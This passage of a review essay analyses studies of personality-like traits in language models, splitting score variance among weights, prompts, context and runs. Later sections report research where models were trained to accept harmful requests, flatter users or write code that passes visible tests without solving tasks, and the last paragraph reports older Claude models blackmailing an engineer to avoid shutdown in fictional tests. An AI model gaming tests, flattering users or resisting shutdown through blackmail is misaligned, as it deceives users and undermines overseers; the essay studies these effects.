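Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, did this on a large scale, although they measured creativity and not personality. They asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. They used 10 prompts and ran each combination 100 times, for 12,000 responses. Software rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted them. The variance divided as follows (the interaction for the number of ideas is what remains after the other three):

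| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Variation between runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The first row gives the between-model share for responses to randomly chosen prompts. If all the models receive the same prompt, that share rises to 40.9 / (40.9 + 12.1 + 10.6) = 64% for originality and 54% for the number of ideas.

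Given these figures, a retest correlation can approach 1 if each score averages many runs with the same prompt. Suppose we run each model twice with the same prompt and correlate the number of ideas across models. The model effect and the interaction are the same in both runs, so the expected correlation is (51.3 + 10.8) / (51.3 + 10.8 + 33.7) = 0.65. If we compare averages of 100 runs instead, the run variance falls from 33.7 to 0.34 and the expected correlation rises to 0.99. But if the second set of 100 runs uses a different prompt, the interaction doesn't carry over and the expected correlation is only 0.82.

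The 36.4% for prompts includes more than the effect of rewording. Four prompts made only minor changes to the basic one (new phrasing, a different order, typing errors, or a ban on titles and colons) and produced about the same originality. The larger improvements came from prompts that told the model more, for example that it should avoid generic ideas or that it was "the most creative person on the planet". Grok 4.1 ranked first with that last prompt and as low as eleventh with others, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second with all ten.

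However, even a minor variant could have side effects. Banning titles and colons reduced the number of ideas and led models to phrase common ideas identically, with more than 100 exact duplicates.

The model's share is probably too high an estimate of a creative trait, for two reasons. All the prompts were about a plastic bottle, so the share includes anything that makes a model good with bottles in particular. Haase and colleagues also used each provider's default settings, which differ between models.

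The share also depends on which models are in the sample, as it does with people, and an older dataset shows how much. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four models a Chinese Big Five questionnaire 100 times each. They also tested 60 people twice, two weeks apart. On the standard version, people's scores on the two tests correlated at 0.76 to 0.90. The models' scores varied from run to run, and the researchers concluded that models are much less stable than people.

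That comparison sets a variance for the models against a correlation for the people. We can put the two on the same scale by calculating a between-model share from the published means and variances, since this share is also the correlation we should expect between two single runs. For neuroticism, on a scale from 12 to 60, the results were:

| Model | Mean | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 33.9 | 7.7 |
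| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek | 18.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 18.4 | 2.3 |

The variance of the four means is about 83 and the average variance between runs is 6.3, so the between-model share is 83 / (83 + 6.3) = 93%. The same calculation gives 76 to 96% for the other traits. By this measure, the four models were about as stable as the 60 people.

But nearly all of the variance in neuroticism comes from the difference between two small models and two large ones. The small models scored close to 36, the midpoint of the scale, which is also about what random answers would give. If we keep only the two large models, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, the between-model share of the variance falls to zero, even though each of them scores more consistently across conversations than either small model.

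Questions about values seem to separate models less clearly. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten items from an international survey, on subjects such as happiness, national pride and abortion. They measured noise by running one prompt with 10 random seeds (numbers that determine the random draws). They measured sensitivity to wording with 30 system prompts, which combined a neutral, friendly or combative tone with ten ways of telling the model that it was a human respondent.

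The noise-to-signal ratio for each model and item was the sum of the standard deviations across seeds and across prompts, divided by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The median ratio was 0.87, and the ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases.

When the ratio is 1, differences between models can still account for most of the variance, because standard deviations don't add the way variances do. If the seeds and the prompts each contribute half the standard deviation that the models do, the ratio is 1 and the variances are 0.25, 0.25 and 1. The models then account for 1 / 1.5 = 67% of the total variance. If all the noise comes from one source and the ratio is still 1, they account for 50%.

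The ratio varied greatly between models, even within one family. The median was 0 for GPT-4o-mini, 1.14 for GPT-4o, and 0.46 for the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figure for Claude may be too low. Anthropic's interface doesn't let users set a seed, so Nguyen and Ahmad recorded no seed variation for it.

Wording alone could make an item much less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" instead of using the survey's "How important is God", because one model often refused the original question. The item's median ratio was 1.45 with the new wording and fell to 0.95 when they restored the original.

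A low ratio for an item can also hide an unstable model. The question of whether homosexuality is justifiable had a median ratio of only 0.57, partly because GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral and Phi3-Mini always chose 10, the top of the scale, so the item couldn't distinguish them. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered differently than it had on the reference prompt in 25 of the 29 other versions. Its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on the ten-point scale, so most of these changes were probably small.

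## How far does context move a model's score?

Repeating a test in fresh conversations keeps the context nearly constant. To measure how far context can move a score, researchers have to change the context on purpose while keeping the weights the same. They have put distressing stories before a questionnaire, told models they were in a bar or getting divorced, falsified a model's earlier answers, and added or removed the chat history.

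A change in context can alter the ranking of models only if it shifts some models' scores more than others, which is called a model-by-context interaction. Distinguishing this interaction from a shift common to all models requires several models and repeated runs.

### Distressing stories

Some of the largest shifts come from studies of anxiety. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the state scale of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, on which totals run from 20 to 80. In one condition, they put a first-person story of about 300 words, describing an event such as a car accident or a military ambush, before the items. In another, they added a relaxation exercise after the story. They sent each item as a separate request with the same texts attached.

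GPT-4 averaged 30.8 without a story, 67.8 after one, and 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed the story. In people, scores up to 37 count as no or low anxiety and scores of 45 or more as high.

Ben-Zion and colleagues ran each of their five stories five times, so the effect of the story can be compared with noise. The variance between the five story averages is 41.3, and the variance between runs of the same story is 8.0 on average. Averaging five runs leaves a fifth of that noise (1.6), so the variance due to the stories is 39.7. The choice of story therefore explains about 39.7 / (39.7 + 8.0) = 83% of the variance among these 25 GPT-4 scores. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and randomized the order of the answer options, so much of the other 17% may be a method effect.

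The stories stayed in the context after the relaxation exercises. With relaxation, the average score was 61.6 for the most distressing story, which was about military service, and about 40 for the other four.

The study tested only one model, so it can't show whether other models would shift by the same amount. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, reran the experiment on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Scores rose after the stories and fell after the relaxation texts in all four, so much of the effect is common to the models. Claude's fall was larger than expected and recurred in repeated runs, so it may be a model-by-context interaction. In the original data, a vacuum-cleaner manual used as a neutral text had also lowered scores, but it didn't in the new runs.

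Here, "expected" means forecast by models from other developers. Schulz and Scheuber showed these models the texts and asked them to predict how a person who had read them would score. The forecasts matched the direction and size of both the rise and the fall, but not the score for each combination of texts. A model that had only learned from books and websites how frightened people fill in questionnaires would produce the same results, so the experiment can't distinguish an anxiety-like process from a plausible continuation of the text.

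Latent state-trait theory doesn't require that distinction, because GPT-4's score of 67.8 estimates a latent state whatever produces it. But the explanation for the shift affects what we can infer about the weights. If the shift comes from descriptions of anxious people in every large model's training data, we can infer little from it about how one model differs from another.

Schulz and Scheuber also discuss a study by Wekenborg and colleagues, who induced sadness, anxiety and other states in several models and then used a mindfulness text to lower the models' ratings of those states. The same text lowered the ratings by more than half in models where the researchers had induced nothing, so at least part of the apparent relief comes directly from adding a calm text.

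All these shifts depend on text in the context, so they disappear in a fresh conversation. Schulz and Scheuber call a state "lasting" only if it survives a fresh start because training has put it into the weights, which in the terms used here means that the trait has changed.

### Described places and life events

Yu and colleagues built their benchmark, PTCBench, to test a wider range of situations, with six places (a bar, a restaurant, a campus, home, a vehicle and work) and six life events (the birth of a child, divorce, a new relationship, marriage, graduation and unemployment). They tested four models, along with AutoGen and CAMEL, two frameworks that add instructions and software to a model so that it can act as an agent. They measured personality with the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, which has a maximum score of 60 per trait. The study produced 39,240 trait records.

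Each model first took the test with no situation described. The second prompt named a place and an event and told the model to "immerse yourself fully in this situation". It also listed the model's earlier scores and some of its earlier answers, and asked it to retake the test "under this new situation".

Yu and colleagues report these changes from the first test, in points:

| System | Places | Life events |
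|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Openness and extraversion up by as much as 10 | Relationship or marriage: extraversion up to +9.3, agreeableness about +5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conscientiousness about −2, neuroticism up to +5 | Divorce: extraversion −10.3, agreeableness −5.6, neuroticism +11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Increases of over 7 in a bar | Divorce: conscientiousness and agreeableness down by over 12, neuroticism up by over 14 |
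| GPT-OSS-120b | Similar to GPT-4o-mini | Negative events: neuroticism up to +17.9 |
| CAMEL | Conscientiousness and extraversion −4 to −6 | Similar, with higher neuroticism after negative events |
| AutoGen | Conscientiousness down by nearly 20 | Unemployment or graduation: conscientiousness −16 to −18, extraversion nearly −10 |

These are large changes. In the first test, Gemini, Claude and AutoGen scored between about 28 and 33 on neuroticism, so a divorce could move one model's score by more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores.

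"You have been at a bar for a while" describes a situation, but nothing happens in it, such as a conversation with someone at the bar. The instructions also suggest that the answers should change, since they show the earlier scores, name a new situation and mention that it might influence the model's reactions. The first test had none of this, so a change in scores mixes the effect of the divorce with the effect of being told to imagine something and respond accordingly.

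Comparing two events avoids most of this problem because the instructions are the same for both. GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism score rose by 2.27 standard deviations with a divorce but by only 0.14 with a marriage, so the event itself clearly matters.

Yu and colleagues conclude that life events change models far more than people, often by more than ten times as much. Their figures don't support this comparison, because the changes are measured in different standard deviations. The human figures come from studies that followed people before and after an event, where the standard deviation reflects how much people differ. For a single model, the standard deviation can only reflect differences between its own runs and prompts, so the less its scores vary, the larger the same change in points looks. For example, Yu and colleagues report that Gemini's extraversion fell by 18.5 standard deviations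 after a divorce. The scale runs from 12 to 60, so the score can't have fallen by more than 48 points, and the standard deviation must have been below 2.6.

The comparison for places has a similar problem. Yu and colleagues took the human coefficients from earlier research on people's daily lives and don't describe converting them to the points of their own test, but they still contrast human values below 0.8 with AutoGen's drops of almost 20 points. Their detailed coefficients for places also disagree with the changes they describe. Gemini's coefficient for extraversion is slightly negative in every place, although they report increases of up to 10 points in the text.

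A more serious problem is that, in the detailed results for life events, every figure for Claude Sonnet 4 is the human figure multiplied by a constant for that trait. For conscientiousness, the human changes after a birth, a divorce and a new relationship are 0.022, 0.096 and 0.154, and Claude's are 0.031, 0.134 and 0.216, each 1.4 times as large. The figures for GPT-OSS-120b follow the same pattern with other constants. Independent measurements would not produce this. The detailed figures also contradict the table above, where Claude's conscientiousness falls by more than 12 points after a divorce instead of rising slightly. For places, all 30 of GPT-OSS-120b's standard errors are identical to Gemini's. Until someone explains or corrects these numbers, the results for Claude and GPT-OSS-120b aren't reliable evidence.

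The remaining systems are Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and the two agent frameworks. Divorce raised neuroticism and lowered extraversion in both Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, which suggests a common effect. A new relationship reduced Gemini's neuroticism by 4.2 standard deviations but left GPT-4o-mini's almost unchanged (+0.2), which looks like an interaction between model and situation. PTCBench tests every system in every situation and repeats the runs, so it could separate these two effects from noise, but Yu and colleagues publish no variance components. They also reran any test whose repeated runs disagreed too much, so the published scores contain less noise than an ordinary user would encounter.

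The larger shifts in the agent frameworks matter for the proposed mapping because both frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini. In the described places, conscientiousness fell by about 2 points for GPT-4o-mini alone, 4 to 6 in CAMEL and nearly 20 in AutoGen. Since the weights were the same, the difference must come from the frameworks, which change what text the model receives and how it handles the test. The framework is therefore part of the situation if we treat the weights as the person, but we could also treat each agent as a separate person who reacts differently to the same place.

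Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini preset personalities with low, medium or high levels of each trait. When the context included a divorce, neuroticism rose by 6.2 points from a low starting level and by 3.6 from a medium one, but fell by 2.7 from a high one. These changes would give a slope β₁ of about −0.2 in Tinhof and Mayer's equation for the effect of a fixed situation. Part of this pattern may come from the limits of the scale, since the high group started at 55 out of 60. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* also describes how one personality prompt can lead to different behaviour in different settings.

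### A model's own earlier answers

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones on a 120-item personality questionnaire. They gave it to seven models both with each item in a new conversation and with all the earlier questions and answers visible.

The history usually made answers more consistent. When the researchers presented the response options in three different orders, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer every time to 45% of the items without the history and 91% with it. As with the larger models that Tosato and colleagues tested, part of this consistency comes from the transcript. The history also changed the scores, most of all in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo.

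Sandhan and colleagues then replaced every earlier answer in the history with option (c), "neither accurate nor inaccurate", which the models had normally chosen for only two or three of the 120 items. With this false history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it for every item.

The false history moved all four models in the same direction but by very different amounts. Chance can't explain this, because the temperature was 0 and the models' answers were stable on the ordinary test. Across three repeats, Gemini and Llama gave identical answers, and the two GPT models repeated at least 84% of theirs. The design can therefore separate the shift common to these four models from the interaction between model and context, although it covers only one kind of false answer.

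Sandhan and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the GPT models partly rely on an "intrinsic personality". A simpler explanation is that the GPT models copy a pattern less readily. A model that copies the pattern by always choosing (c) scores 3 on every trait, so with this history Gemini and Llama would be in the same state, however much their scores differed in fresh conversations.

The models are old, and there seems to be no direct replication with current ones. Ordinary conversation may have a milder effect. In *Stable Personas* (2026), which included GPT 5.1, the models' average self-report scores in the default condition changed by −1.3 to +3.2 points between the 6th and 18th turns, while the averages at the 6th turn differed by up to about 8 points between models.

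A good test of the effect of conversation history keeps everything else constant. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) describes a design that asks the same questions in the same order, either in one continuous conversation or each in a new conversation. Every combination of conditions has five sessions from each of five products, so researchers can check whether history affects some products more than others.

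### Chat history and ordinary replies

Questionnaires may exaggerate the effect of history because their items are repetitive. Hao (2026), in *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs*, instead studied replies to messages from real online chats in which pairs of people worked on science problems. Hao took 61 messages from late in these chats and had GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano answer each one 100 times with the preceding chat and 100 times without it.

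Software then rated how similar the replies were in meaning, where 1 means identical:

| Replies compared | Typical similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, same context | 0.72 to 0.80 |
| Different models, same context | 0.44 to 0.60 |
| Same model, with and without the history | 0.40 to 0.45 |

Adding the history changed a model's replies at least as much as switching to another model did. Each model answered 100 times in each condition, so we know this change is far larger than sampling noise.

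The result doesn't mean that the models have weak personalities. Someone who joins a chat halfway through also answers differently from someone who has read it all, and a good conversation partner should use the earlier messages. The replies might differ completely in content and still be equally friendly. Late messages also have the longest histories, which probably increases the effect.

Hao did find an interaction in how varied the replies were. With the history, GPT-4o mini's 100 replies became less similar to one another, by 0.04, while GPT-5.4's became slightly more similar, by 0.01. History therefore affected the spread of replies differently in the two models, but a similarity score can't show whether one model became warmer and another colder.

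### Self-reports and behaviour in separate sessions

Different kinds of measurement should also agree if they reflect the same trait. A model that describes itself as resistant to social pressure should resist it when someone disagrees, even in another conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (June 2026) tested this with 11 models and four tasks. In the honesty task, the models answered factual questions and rated their confidence before and after a review. In the sycophancy task, they answered a moral dilemma, saw an opposing opinion and answered again. The other two tasks were a card game with rewards and penalties and a test of stereotyped associations.

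Besides a Big Five questionnaire, the researchers used items about the specific behaviour, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully". They gave each model the questions and the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones. The Big Five scores predicted almost nothing in either case. The specific items gave these correlations with behaviour:

| Task | Same session | Separate sessions |
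|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Self-reported sycophancy was linked to sycophantic behaviour only when both were measured in the same conversation. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in the shared and separate arrangements (correlation 0.59), but their behaviour in one did not predict their behaviour in the other (−0.02). The researchers conclude that the questionnaire influenced the behaviour. A model that has just answered questions about deferring to others is more likely to defer, or to resist, afterwards. In latent state-trait terms, the self-report and the behaviour shared a state when they were measured in the same conversation.

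The researchers calculated each correlation within one model, across 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version. The weights were the same in all 54, so differences between weights can't produce the correlations, and the links that remained in separate sessions aren't evidence of traits. Each pair of separate sessions still had the same system prompt and temperature. If a prompt makes a model both report and show more honesty, it will produce a link even across separate sessions.

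How the researchers scored behaviour may also create a correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour. Each task had two versions of the questionnaire, about opposite policies. For implicit bias, these were sorting without bias and sorting quickly and intuitively. The researchers reversed the sign of the behaviour score where necessary so that a higher score always meant following the policy. Suppose a model's bias score is 0.5 every time, and it rates its intention to sort without bias at 5 and its intention to sort intuitively at 3. After the reversal, the behaviour scores are −0.5 and +0.5, so the correlation is −1 even though the behaviour never changed.

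This could account for much of the negative link for implicit bias, which was strongest in the two Claude models. The researchers instead suggest that safety training changes what models say about bias more than it changes their associations. They report that the link also held in an analysis of the differences between the two policies, which should avoid the problem. They had no equally good check for honesty.

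Sharing a conversation strengthened the correlation between words and behaviour much more in some models than in others, which the averages don't show. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the overall correlation was 0.75 in the same session and 0.65 in separate ones, while for Qwen 235B it fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate sessions.

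To test for a trait of the weights, we would average each model's self-reports and behaviour over many contexts and check whether models that report more of the trait also show more of it in separate sessions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* mentions that differences between models in self-report correlate with differences in behaviour, and recommends using self-reports to help choose between models. This is the study's most direct evidence for a trait, but with 11 models a correlation must exceed about 0.6 to be significant at the 5% level.

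## Can a stable disposition come from the context?

A chatbot that always runs with a system prompt to act as a stern judge will seem stern by nature, although the sternness comes from the context. Several studies have measured how stable such assigned characters are.

### Seven models with the same personas

*Stable Personas*, published in January 2026, tested this with seven models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers told each model to be a person with low, moderate or high symptoms of ADHD, and added a default condition with no persona. In each of 3,473 fresh conversations, the model described a typical workday and then filled in a 12-item questionnaire with totals from 0 to 36. Three models that had not seen the persona prompts also rated the descriptions on a matching form for observers. The variance divided as follows:

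| Source | Self-report | Observer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Version of the persona prompt | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Residual | 6.8% | 7.2% |

The average self-report was 1.2 for the low persona and 29.0 for the high one, whichever company's model was answering. The trait share is very large if we treat the persona as the person, and all of it comes from text in the context. It is close to zero if we treat the weights as the person.

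The self-reports alone would be weak evidence. The personas were based on diagnostic criteria for ADHD, and the questionnaire asks about the same symptoms, so a model could work out its answers from its instructions. The observer models were given only the workday descriptions. Five psychologists also rated 20 of these descriptions, and their average ratings agreed closely with the observer models' (ICC 0.95).

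The researchers interpret the residual as variation between identical conversations, but it also includes differences in how each model plays each persona, because their analysis has no term for that interaction. For the moderate persona, Claude averaged 15.7 and GPT OSS 22.1, and Claude's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.8. Chance therefore accounts for less than 6.8% of the variance. But every conversation was about a workday, so we can't tell whether the personas would be as stable in other situations.

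### The share depends on the personas

The 92% also depends on which personas the researchers chose. We can calculate what they would have found with other selections from the means and standard deviations they published, giving each condition equal weight:

| Conditions compared | Average self-reports | Persona share |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high | 1.2 and 29.0 | 98% |
| All four | 1.2, 14.7, 18.5 and 29.0 | 90% |
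| Moderate and high | 18.5 and 29.0 | 71% |
| Default and moderate | 14.7 and 18.5 | 17% |

For the moderate and high personas, each mean is 5.25 points from their midpoint, so the variance between personas is 5.25² = 27.6. The average variance within the two conditions is 11.3, so differences between personas account for 27.6 / (27.6 + 11.3) = 71% of the total variance. All rows draw on the same set of answers and differ only in which personas they include.

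Some of the same researchers got a very different result with personas that were more alike. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) told six models to play one of five patients from published case studies. The models then filled in an eating disorder questionnaire, scored from 0 to 6. The model accounted for 49% of the variance in scores and the patient for only 14%.

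The real patients had scored between 2.64 and 5.25, but the models' average scores for them were all between 4.92 and 5.48. The models gave nearly every patient the maximum for concern about weight and body shape, whatever the case study described. They did distinguish the patients on questions about dieting, where the patient accounted for 47% of the variance in scores and the model for 13%.

Another 35% of the variance in total scores was residual. Judging by the published averages and the spread between runs, about half of this appears to be an interaction between model and patient. For example, Claude gave the patient with purging disorder 4.08 and Llama gave her 5.37, but their scores for the patient with bulimia were much closer.

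Haase and colleagues also gave four of the models the same task with no persona, and with the persona of a healthy 25-year-old woman:

| Model | No persona | Healthy woman | Patient with bulimia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 5.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.59 | 0.17 | 5.04 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.33 | 0.19 | 5.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.45 | 0.00 | 5.68 |

Without a persona, the four models' averages cover nearly the whole scale. The prompt was the same for all of them, so the differences come from the models. Either persona almost eliminates these differences. In the last two columns alone, the persona accounts for over 99% of the variance in the averages.

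The scores without a persona are poor estimates of how the models normally describe themselves, because before the questionnaire the models had to write about their eating, including a Friday night with pizza and leftover cake in the fridge. Haase and colleagues think this task led some models to write as someone with an eating disorder. GPT 5.4 scored 0 in 47 of 50 runs and pointed out that it has no body, yet observers gave its stories an average of 1.89. Even so, the weights clearly have a large effect when the context doesn't specify who is speaking.

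### Characters in changing conversations

A disposition should also stay stable when the topic of conversation changes. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had 21 models play 60 characters from Tolkien's books and 50 real people. Each character first had a short conversation about grammar, chess, history, a poem or a joke, and then answered a 40-item questionnaire about ten values, such as tradition and benevolence. They ranked the characters on each value after each topic and measured how closely the rankings matched between topics.

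The best model, Mixtral, reached an average correlation of 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. Studies of human values found higher correlations, 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28, even though those intervals lasted years and the simulated characters had only talked about something else for a few messages.

These correlations compare single sets of answers, with the response options in random order, so they mix the effect of the topic with noise. Correlating two runs after the same topic would show how much is noise. The models, which include Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are also old, and newer ones may do better. But the result shows why stability in an unchanging context, such as the fixed profiles of the simulated Reddit users, isn't enough.

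When the conversations grew from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's correlation for the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, yet each character still ranked its own ten values in much the same order after every topic. This can happen if the characters become more alike. If Gandalf and Sauron both always put benevolence first and power last, each has a steady profile, but little distinguishes them. Kovač and colleagues confirmed that the characters were moving toward a similar set of values, and suspect that training models to be assistants causes this.

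The effect of a personality prompt on behaviour can also vary with the setting. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave an agent a high or low level of one Big Five trait and put it in four conversations with a neutral partner: getting acquainted, arguing about a refund, agreeing on which artworks to save from a fire, and responding to someone in distress. Ratings by a language model distinguished high from low levels most clearly in the getting-acquainted chat and the artwork task, and less clearly in the other two.

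The effect on decisions could reverse between tasks. Agents with high neuroticism reached agreement about the artworks in 90% of cases, compared with 30% for low neuroticism, but in the refund dispute the rates were 0% for high neuroticism and 10% for low. All the rates are multiples of 10%, so each condition may have had only ten conversations, and the difference in the refund dispute could come from a single conversation.

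Word choice hardly changed between the four settings. Agents with high agreeableness scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive emotion words in every setting, and those with low agreeableness scored 4.6 or 4.7. The same prompt therefore looks like a fixed trait when we count words, even though its effect on decisions seems to depend on the situation. Han and colleagues favour the situation-dependent view and compare their results to Whole Trait Theory, in which a trait is a distribution of states.

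### Drift toward the default

The influence of a persona prompt often fades in long conversations. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions at each cut. They also ran every dialogue without a persona.

The characters' interview-based Big Five scores moved away from their correct values and toward those of the same model without a persona. The change was larger when the user asked for practical help, such as recipes and travel plans, than when the user interviewed the character about itself. Playing the vampire Lestat, Gemma 3 initially answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but it refused after 102 rounds in the role.

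Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing transcript dilutes the persona description until it can no longer override tendencies from training. If so, the weights have a lasting influence that a strong persona hides in short conversations. They also found less drift in larger models, and few real conversations come close to 100 rounds.

*Stable Personas* found a similar decline much sooner. Between the 6th and 18th turns, observer ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0 for the high persona and from 13.2 to 10.8 for the moderate one, while the default rose slightly from 1.4 to 1.8. Both personas lost about 24% of their distance from the default. But because the default is close to zero, a pull toward it would look the same as symptoms coming up less often. *Stable Personas* mentions that the topic may have drifted and that the observer models may judge longer texts differently.

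The models' questionnaire answers did not follow their behaviour. In the ADHD study, self-reports changed by no more than 0.2 points on average for the three personas. In the eating-disorder study, they rose slightly in four of five models over nine exchanges. This rise moved Claude and GPT 5.4 away from their defaults, since both had scored far lower without a persona. A model with its persona description still in the context can apparently keep reporting the symptoms after it has begun to show them less.

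To attribute the drift to the weights, we would need to compare what the same character drifts toward in different models. If Lestat becomes more like Gemma's default when Gemma plays him and more like Qwen's when Qwen does, then what he drifts toward depends on the weights. If he becomes the same polite assistant in both, we can learn little from the drift about what distinguishes one model from another.

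### Training a personality into the weights

A developer who wants a disposition to last can try fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, fine-tuned five small or older models on about 2,100 essays by people with known Big Five profiles. Afterwards, the models' questionnaire answers varied about 15 to 33% less.

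The models had not acquired the right personality, although the one they had looks more stable. The researchers classed each trait as high or low, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles, and checked how many a model could reproduce. Guessing would get one right on average. A version of Gemma without fine-tuning did best, with three, and no fine-tuned model got more than two. The prompt in the stability test also told the model which traits to have, so the test can't show that a personality had moved from the context into the weights.

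Training can certainly change behaviour, though. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to accept harmful requests. They used no system prompt in training, and then tested the model with and without one:

| System prompt | Original model accepts | Trained model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse harmful requests | 0% | 26.2% |
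| Accept harmful requests | 76.1% | 100% |

The two sets of weights differ by 100 percentage points without a system prompt, but by only about 25 with either prompt. The training changed the model's response in every context, but someone who tested it only with the safety prompt would greatly underestimate the change.

Context can almost completely override some other internal changes. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) steered the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B toward extraversion without changing its weights. This changed which statements the model selected to describe itself, but adding a character description to the prompt could easily override the effect.

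### Behaviour that stays with its prompt

The context used in training can determine where the new behaviour appears. In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two models on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, praising the user's solution, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the task. Each training run taught one model one behaviour under one of 15 system prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant". They tested the resulting 120 fine-tuned models under all the prompts.

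They measured a behaviour's narrowness as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. If a model mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and in 20% under the others, the narrowness is 70 percentage points. Behaviours spread more widely to other prompts when the training prompt produced internal activations closer to those of the model's default persona. The correlation between distance from the default persona and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

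Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the distance was a cause of the narrowness. They trained a model to respond to a "Playful" system prompt as if the prompt were absent. The prompt was still in the context, but the changed weights made it matter much less. When they next taught the model a behaviour under this prompt, the behaviour spread more widely than in a model without the extra training. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for praising the user, from 18.5 to about zero for cheating on code, and from 61.9 to 51.3 for mentioning goblins.

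A developer could also do the reverse, by training a model with no system prompt to answer as it would with the stern-judge prompt. Write w for the old weights, w′ for the new ones, p for the persona prompt and c for the rest of the context. If the training worked perfectly, then for every c

τ(w′, c) = τ(w, p and c)

A disposition would produce the same expected scores whether it came from the weights or from a prompt that never changes, so a researcher would calculate the same traits and states from them. Latent state-trait analysis therefore can't distinguish the two sources, and a researcher has to change the prompt to find out which one the disposition comes from.

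### How far a trained disposition spreads

The kind of behaviour matters too. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user. The training covered a single subject, such as medicine, and the researchers then measured how often the behaviour appeared in others. To compare the rates, they converted each into a position z on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The results for a pair of subjects lay close to a straight line:

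z(new subject) = α + β × z(trained subject)

The slope, β, measures how much the rate in the new subject changes with the rate in the trained one. The two rates were nearly equal for flattery, so a model that learned to flatter people about legal questions did so almost as often in other subjects. Unsafe advice carried over less to other subjects.

How far unsafe advice spread also depended on which weights the training changed. A model processes text in a series of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues changed only three at a time. When they trained on medical questions and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Suppose α is −0.5 in both cases and 90% of the medical answers are unsafe. Then 62% of the home repair answers would be unsafe after training the first three layers, and 49% after training the last three.

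The lines were similar across models, but in a model left out of the calculation they predicted flattery better than unsafe advice. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar difference. When models were trained in one field to be sycophantic or to invent facts, the behavior carried over strongly to other fields, while an "evil" character carried over more weakly.

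Training meant to make models behave well has the same problem. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is a very different task. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

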